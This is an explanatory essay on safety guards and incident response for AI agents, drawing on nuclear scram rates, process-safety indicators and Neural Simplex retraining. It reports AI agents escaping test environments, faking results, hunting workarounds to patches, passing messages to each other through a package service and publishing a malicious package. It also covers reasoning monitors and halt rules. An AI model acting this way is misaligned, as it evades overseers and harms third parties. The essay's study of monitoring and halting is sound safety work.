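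AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each hacking test instead of granting it by default. It is also adding checks that the intended solution works and making its network controls more fine-grained so that tests can stay realistic. By October, Anthropic had written that open internet access was no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests.

Sealed environments still make tests less realistic. A human attacker can look up a new vulnerability or download a tool, but a model in a sealed environment can't, so its score may be too low. That is a serious error for testers who want to know the worst a model could do. They can reduce it by copying useful tools and documents into the environment in advance, but the model will still lack anything they didn't think to copy. Anthropic still allows for tests that need the internet. For unreleased models, it will first work with the evaluator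 to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt runs that go out of bounds.

Clear instructions suit a test of hacking skill because they make the test safer without making the model less skilled. But a model that stays within bounds because the prompt listed them may not do so for a user who never mentions any. Testing how a model behaves without such instructions is safe only in the simulated outside world.

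### Counting triggers as warnings

Older industries treat the number of triggers as a measure of safety in its own right. A nuclear reactor's protection system can *scram* the reactor, which means shutting it down very quickly, and operators can do the same by hand. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counts every unplanned scram at every plant, even when the shutdown works perfectly and nothing else happens. NRC's *Inspection Manual by Cornerstone* defines the rate as

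scrams in the last four quarters × 7,000 / hours of operation in the last four quarters

A typical plant runs for about 7,000 hours a year. A reactor with four scrams in 6,000 hours has a rate of 4.7 per 7,000 hours. The NRC may increase oversight when the rate is above 3, must respond when it is above 6, and regards a rate above 25 as unacceptable.

According to NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024), the NRC set the lowest of these limits so that about 95% of plants would fall below it. For the other two, it used risk models to find how many harmless scrams would raise the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core by 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000.

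Some industry representatives objected to counting manual scrams, because operators might hesitate to shut down a reactor if doing so made their plant look worse. The NRC tested a replacement measure for six months, found that it would probably miss some scrams, and kept the original. The objection is still reasonable, and it applies equally to a warehouse supervisor who earns a larger bonus when the robots stop less often.

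The NRC also compared its indicators with its earlier judgements of 17 reactors. Together, the indicators generally separated the poor plants from the superior ones but were less good at identifying the average ones. Some plants had poor ratings because of design problems that no indicator measured. The NRC therefore uses the indicators together with inspections, and it expects a few serious events to happen with little or no warning.

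Refineries and chemical plants have a similar system. The American Petroleum Institute's *Recommended Practice 754* (2021) sorts safety indicators into four tiers. The top two count accidents, mainly releases of dangerous material. The third includes demands on safety systems, alongside events such as a process leaving its safe operating limits. "Demand" is the field's term for a trigger, such as a relief valve opening because the pressure has risen too high. The fourth tier measures how well a company carries out its safety procedures.

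CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022), from a chemical engineers' safety centre, counts a valid signal to a mechanical shutdown device as a demand, whether or not the device responds. Finding that someone has left a guard bypassed also counts as a near miss. How thoroughly a company investigates should depend on what could have happened as well as on what did. A rise in reports after a company starts counting is often a good sign, because people have begun to notice and report problems. CCPS warns against using these counts to compare sites, since they depend too much on local equipment.

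Engineers could use the same method for a learned controller. Suppose the warehouse robots normally trigger their guards ten times a month, after adjusting for how often they meet people. If triggers are independent, a rule to investigate any month with 16 or more would cause a false alarm about once every 20 months. If the true rate doubled, the rule would have an 84% chance of detecting it in the first month. The engineers would have to recalculate the normal rate whenever they changed the guard.

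AI companies publish no comparable rate for their agents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically. Without the total number of agent runs, we can't tell from this count whether the problem is growing.

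### Retraining from triggers

Records of triggers can also serve as training data. In the original Simplex design, once the backup takes over, it stays in control until a person re-enables the main controller. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, use the backup's time in control to correct the neural network that made the mistake.

They tested the idea on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 fixed obstacles. Its top speed was 0.8 metres per second, and its backup controller braked, turned to a safe heading and drove on slowly enough to stay recoverable. The system works as follows:

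1. The guard simulates each proposed action for a tenth of a second. If the rover could then no longer stop 20 centimetres from an obstacle, the backup takes over.
2. The network keeps proposing actions in *shadow mode*, without controlling the rover.
3. For each proposal, the system simulates what would have happened and stores the state, the proposed action, the simulated next state and a reward. An action that would trigger the guard loses 20,000 points, and reaching the target earns 10,000.
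4. The training algorithm updates the network after each step that the backup is in control.
5. The network gets control back once the rover is far enough from every obstacle.

At top speed, the backup takes over about 41 centimetres from an obstacle, and the network resumes control only beyond 81 centimetres. The gap prevents rapid switching, like the two thresholds on Nesti and colleagues' pendulum. The shadow proposals are in effect very short replays that provide samples of the network's worst outputs without executing them.

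Phan and colleagues ran the rover from 10,000 random starting points. The guard triggered in 456 runs, which led to about 71,000 updates. They then tested four versions of the network by itself, each from the same 1,000 starting points, ending a run whenever the guard would have triggered.

| Updates | Guard would have triggered | Ran out of time | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 35 | 865 |
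| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

Retraining cut triggers by more than 90% and got the rover to its target more often. Three million further steps of ordinary training helped much less. The comparison slightly favors retraining, because the system also stored the network's proposals during normal driving, which adds about 1.4 million steps if runs lasted about as long as in the tests. Progress was also uneven. After 20,000 updates, the network timed out more often and earned a lower average reward than before retraining. A paired test like this one would catch such a decline before the network is put back into use.

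An artificial pancreas, which doses insulin for people with diabetes, improved even more. Its backup can only switch off the pump, and insulin already given can't be removed, so the guard has to act early. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the controller. The guard triggered in 250 of the first 400 simulated runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. In the final tests, the original controller triggered the guard in all 1,000 runs and the retrained one in none. Because the original controller was so poor, the rover result is a better indication of how much retraining can improve a reasonably good policy.

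What the system records matters as much here as in ordinary training. On a simulated pendulum, Phan and colleagues compared training on the backup's action in place of each unsafe one with penalising the unsafe proposal and ending the episode safely. With both learning algorithms they tried, the policies trained by replacement proposed an unsafe action in all 1,000 test runs, while those trained by penalty never did. The methods differ in two respects, but the most likely explanation is that the policies trained by replacement were never trained on an example of an unsafe action with a bad outcome.

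Shadow mode needs a simulator that can predict the machine's next step. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) favours a less demanding version. It penalises the proposal that triggered the guard, then trains the learned controller on the actions the backup carries out while in control. The results of those actions are real, so the system doesn't have to simulate anything.

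Both designs can correct only the mistakes the guard detects, and like any trigger penalty, they may teach a policy to exploit what the guard misses. They also produce a new policy after every trigger, so earlier test results apply to a version that has since been replaced. Engineers should keep some recorded triggers out of the retraining data for testing the new version.

### Patch, retrain or stop

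After a trigger, engineers can patch the weakness that the policy found, retrain the policy, or halt the system until they understand what happened. For most of the warehouse robot's triggers, the engineers only need to keep count, because they expect a few each month and know why they happen.

Patching is quick and often the right fix for a simple fault, such as a scanner mounted too high. It works less well against a policy that is searching for workarounds. OpenAI's repairs in early July held for only a day after the tests restarted, because they blocked some workarounds but didn't stop the policy from searching for more.

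Retraining changes the policy itself, but it requires a correct diagnosis of the failure. If a model attacked outsiders because its task was impossible, penalising the attack leaves the impossible task in place, and training can still reward a different trick. Anthropic's rollback and its month-long freeze on training tasks addressed the cause.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, makes the strictest argument for halting. LessWrong's *Non-Adversarial Principle* sets out his rule that very advanced AI should be designed so that it and its operators never come into conflict. Engineers should build an AI that wouldn't misuse the internet if it had access, and then leave it disconnected anyway, just as a nuclear plant has a containment shell although nobody plans for the core to melt. If the AI does try to escape, the engineers should be astonished and find out which of their assumptions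 was wrong, rather than congratulate themselves on their barrier. Yudkowsky (2017), in *The AI must tolerate your safety measures*, adds that for every safety measure, designers should immediately ask how to keep it from setting the AI against its programmers.

The principle can't apply to every guard. A policy in early training will drive at people, so guard triggers are routine at that stage. Hacking tests are harder to classify because the model is told to search for ways past barriers, and Anthropic's rules require it to attack its own test environment first. This search is a useful inspection when it is instructed and supervised, but if the model searches without instruction, an assumption about it has failed. How to build an AI that never starts such a search is still a major open problem, according to LessWrong.

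A sensible rule is therefore to halt when a trigger is of an unexpected kind or when the harm could have been severe. By that rule, OpenAI should have halted its tests in May because agents were leaving one another messages on a package service. The messages had harmed nobody, but no one had an explanation showing that further runs would be safe.

Whether a warning leads to a halt also depends on whether reviewers must justify stopping or justify continuing. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag because its reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms tend to expect another, so it would probably help to require a written reason for each dismissal and have a second person check a sample.

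OpenAI went further and put the burden of proof on those who want to continue after an alert. Its monitors of models' reasoning should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers the page. The port-sweep alert in June was correct, so a rule like this would have called for a pause.

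An agent can do much more in 30 minutes than a person can. PyPI removed Mythos 5's malicious package within an hour, but 15 systems had already installed it. For actions that can do damage this quickly, a guard has to block them before people investigate. The 30-minute rule is better suited to warnings whose meaning is unclear, where automatic stops would cause too many false interventions.

A halt is useful only if engineers preserve the evidence and decide in advance what would justify a restart. After the first break-in, OpenAI preserved the package service's storage but resumed testing before the leaders responsible for incident response understood the message board. It was stricter after the second break-in. By 23 July it had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down, and two days later it stopped all training and use of the model itself. It would be reasonable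 to restart only after engineers can reproduce the trigger in a replay, can name the assumption that failed, and have searched older records for the same pattern. The changed system should then pass replays that engineers did not use to design the fix.

METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. According to The Decoder, it is asking for them to have broad access, including the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Transcripts alone would let outsiders check a company's account of an incident, but they would also need the model to replay it.
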